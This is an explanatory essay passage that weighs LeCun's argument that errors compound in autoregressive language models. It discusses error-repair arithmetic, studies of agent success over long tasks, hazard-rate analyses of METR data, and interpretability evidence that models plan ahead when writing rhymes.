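The earlier 200-step example used this formula with *e* at 1%. Repairing nine errors in ten has the same effect as cutting *e* to 0.1%, which raises the success rate on a 100-step task from 37% to 90%.

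| Steps | No repair | 9 in 10 errors repaired | 99 in 100 errors repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 37% | 90% | 99% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 37% | 90% |
| 10,000 | practically 0 | 0.005% | 37% |

With repair, a task of a given difficulty can be about ten times longer before the success rate falls to the same level, but it still falls. In the thread that *自己回帰モデルのLLMは必ず誤る* reproduces, LeCun wrote that training can likewise make *e* smaller but can't eliminate the problem. This is mathematically correct, but it is also true of any worker who sometimes makes a mistake and misses it, so it can't by itself show that language models are a dead end. What matters is how low the rate of unrepaired errors can get.

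The rate of fatal errors per token must already be very small. A model that writes 20,000 tokens of reasoning and reaches the right answer half the time can make only about one fatal error per 29,000 tokens. It may make many more mistakes than that if it corrects them, as in "17 × 6 = 112, no, 102".

The formula leaves out this possibility. Miranda (2026) accepts the algebra in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument* but says it is an open question whether errors in real systems are independent and impossible to recover from. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026), a more formal version of the argument, assumes that later tokens never undo an earlier error. Sawtell-Rickson (2025) writes in *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?* that LeCun himself called independence a strong assumption in a 2024 interview.

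Dropping the assumption that errors are independent doesn't necessarily favor the models, because one mistake may make the next more likely. Sinha and colleagues tested this by giving models a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. On each turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The task required no planning or outside knowledge. Most models were almost perfectly accurate on the first turn, but even Qwen3-32B, the best of those answering without reasoning first, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs within 15 turns.

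The researchers then rewrote the record of earlier turns to contain more or fewer errors. The more errors the record contained, the more often the model got turn 100 wrong. Larger models were no less affected. A likely explanation is that a model trained to continue text in the most probable way will continue an error-filled record with more errors. Models that reasoned before answering didn't have this problem. In a test of how many steps a model could carry out in one turn, GPT-5 completed more than 2,100 and Claude 4 Sonnet completed 432.

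Sinha and colleagues also turned LeCun's formula around. If each step succeeds with probability *p*, the number of steps a model can complete with success rate *s* is approximately

*H* = ln *s* / ln *p*

For a 50% success rate, this gives 69 steps when *p* is 99% and 693 when *p* is 99.9%, so an improvement of less than one percentage point makes the achievable task ten times longer. The compounding that LeCun treats as fatal also means that small gains in accuracy can have very large effects.

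Real failures do not always fit the formula. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) found that a constant chance of failure per step best described the results in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task. In the rest, success stayed high up to a certain task length and then dropped sharply. *The Architecture of Errors* (2026) discusses arithmetic in which accuracy fell from 59% with three-digit numbers to 4% with four-digit ones. If the work grows with the square of the number of digits, as it does in long multiplication, a constant error rate would predict a fall to only about 39%. Something besides the steady accumulation of errors must have gone wrong, such as the lack of a method that works for larger numbers.

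### Do agents have a half-life?

The formula matters more for agents because they may work for hours. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, found that a constant chance of failure for each minute a human would need to do the task fitted METR's results about as well as METR's own curve. Under this model, each agent has its own half-life. If an agent's half-life is one hour, it completes one-hour tasks half the time and two-hour tasks a quarter of the time.

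This seemed to support LeCun. Ord took the pattern as indirect evidence that a long task is a chain of subtasks, that failing any one of them can ruin the whole task, and that agents were not very good at recovering from mistakes. People did better on long tasks than a half-life would predict. Their success rate was about 50% at an hour and a half, which implies 6% at 12 hours, but their actual rate at 12 hours was above 20%.

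Hamilton (2026) then fitted a slightly more flexible curve to METR's data,

*S*(*t*) = exp(−(*t*/*λ*)ᵏ)

where *S* is the chance of completing a task of length *t*, and *λ* sets the time scale. If *k* is 1, the failure rate is constant. If *k* is below 1, the rate falls as the task goes on, so an agent that survives the start will probably finish. Hamilton found *k* below 1 for every model, at 0.6 to 0.9 for the best ones, and 0.37 for people. In February 2026, Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, accepted the result and gave up the constant rate.

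However, this curve can be misleading when tasks vary in difficulty, as Ord had noted in a footnote to his first paper. Suppose half of all tasks are easy and half are hard. An agent gets through each hour of an easy task 90% of the time and each hour of a hard one 10% of the time, so it completes 50% of one-hour tasks. It completes 41% of two-hour tasks (the average of 0.9² and 0.1²), far above the 25% that a half-life of one hour would imply. The agent appears to become more reliable after the first hour because the attempts that survive it are mostly on easy tasks, even though its failure rate stays constant within each task.

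Zhao (2026) proved in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that such a success curve can't show that the failure rate falls within a task. Running the same task twice gives more information. In the example, both runs of a one-hour task succeed 41% of the time (the average of 81% and 1%), the same as the success rate for a single two-hour task. The two rates match whenever the failure rate is constant within tasks and the mix of easy and hard tasks is the same at every length. If agents do worse on two-hour tasks than on pairs of one-hour runs, the failure rate rises within tasks.

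In METR's data, none of Zhao's main analyses clearly showed a falling rate. In an older release, pairs of runs from separate batches pointed to a rising rate for the five strongest models. Results from the newer release were less consistent. Nine of the ten strongest models seemed to have a rising rate when Zhao used all pairs of runs, but none did when Zhao used only tasks that people had been timed on. The data also can't show whether a rising rate would mean that mistakes build up or that long tasks are harder per minute for an agent than for a person.

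How far the curve has moved matters more for LeCun's argument than its exact shape. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% time horizon of 59 minutes in the data Ord first used. METR's figure for Claude Mythos Preview, about a year later, was at least 16 hours. Both systems produce text one token at a time, so any limit this method imposes on the time horizon is above one hour.

Agents also seem to have become better at recovering from errors. In METR's original study, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), researchers read a sample of failed runs and found that newer models adapted to their mistakes much more often than GPT-4, which tended to repeat actions that didn't work. The newer models still struggled when they got no clear feedback. This fits LeCun's division between code and the physical world rather well, because an agent can learn from a failed test that its program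 is wrong, while a robot that puts up a shelf gets no signal that the shelf will fall down a week later.

Prediction errors also accumulate when a flat world model has to look many small steps ahead, according to the H-JEPA paper as reported in 字母榜's *反对Agent，反对RSI，杨立昆新模型反对当下一切AI叙事* (2026). LeCun proposes taking fewer, coarser steps and checking against the world after each one. A language-model agent that works through a list of subgoals and runs tests after each does much the same, although people have often built that routine into its harness.

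### Looking ahead inside a model

LeCun's slides also claimed that language models "can't plan their answer". Researchers can check this by looking inside a model while it writes, as Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic did with Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). They identified features, which are patterns of internal activity that correspond to particular words or ideas, and switched individual features on or off to see what changed.

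In one test, the model had to complete a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". Before it wrote any of the second line, features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active. It then wrote a line about hunger that ended in "rabbit". When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" feature, it wrote a different line that ended in "habit". When they inserted a feature for "green", it wrote a sensible line ending in "green", even though this no longer rhymed. The model had evidently chosen the last word first and fitted the others to it. The researchers found features of this kind in about half of the poems they examined.

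This is good evidence that a model can prepare more than one token at a time, even though it writes only one at a time. It is less clear whether this is planning in the sense used so far. The model had two candidates for its final word, but the study doesn't show that it predicted a whole line for each and compared the two lines.

The ability also seems to be limited. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen looked for it in the Qwen3 models. In simple cases, larger models represented an upcoming word such as "accountant" early enough to write "an" rather than "a" before it. When writing couplets, the models often settled on a rhyme in advance, but even the larger ones seldom did much to prepare for it.

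In *Emergent Temporal Abstractions in Autoregressive Models*, Kobayashi and colleagues (2025) found something closer to a hierarchy. They trained models to predict the next step in recordings of agents pursuing a series of subgoals, either in grid worlds or with a simulated walking robot. A second network then learned to steer the first by altering its internal activity. It learned a set of controllers, each of which made the first model carry out a meaningful stretch of behaviour, such as going to a particular place, and then stop. These controllers closely resemble the options that Sutton and colleagues defined in 1999. By choosing among controllers instead of single steps, the system learned new tasks that ordinary reinforcement learning failed to learn.

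The result counts against a strong form of the third premise, because a model trained only to predict the next item learned something that could serve as the lower level of a hierarchy. But the worlds were small, the recordings already contained subgoals, and the researchers had to add the network that chose between controllers. The study doesn't show that a large language model does this on its own.

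### From a rhyme to a project

Planning a rhyme is very different from planning a project. To end a line with "rabbit", the model plans less than a dozen words ahead, using only its own vocabulary, and nothing outside it can interfere. Someone who moves a website to a new server has to choose subgoals before knowing which are possible. The plan must last for hours, survive surprises and change when one of them matters.

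An agent can write its plan in a file and reread it, as a person would, instead of holding the whole project in its internal activity. Studies of how models plan rhymes are then largely irrelevant, and success depends on whether the agent chooses a good plan and keeps to it. Agents have often failed to do this unless the harness made them. An agent can also write a program that searches through possible actions. These methods don't show that the model has learned hierarchical planning in LeCun's sense, but they allow a model with limited foresight to be part of a system that plans.

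That possibility makes the argument's conclusion unclear. "More training of this kind" might mean more prediction of text alone, which few developers now rely on. If it also covers images, reinforcement learning and practice with tools, the third premise needs much more support than either the byte count or the compounding formula provides. An agent could also use a learned world model as a tool, to predict the results of an action before taking it. Such an agent would meet LeCun's demand that it predict the consequences of its actions, although its language model would not have learned to do so from text. LeCun would presumably say that the world model was the important part, and his company's success or failure may give some idea of whether he is right. He doesn't expect a quick answer, and told an audience at Brown University that, at the very best, people might be convinced within five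 years that AI is on a good path towards human intelligence.
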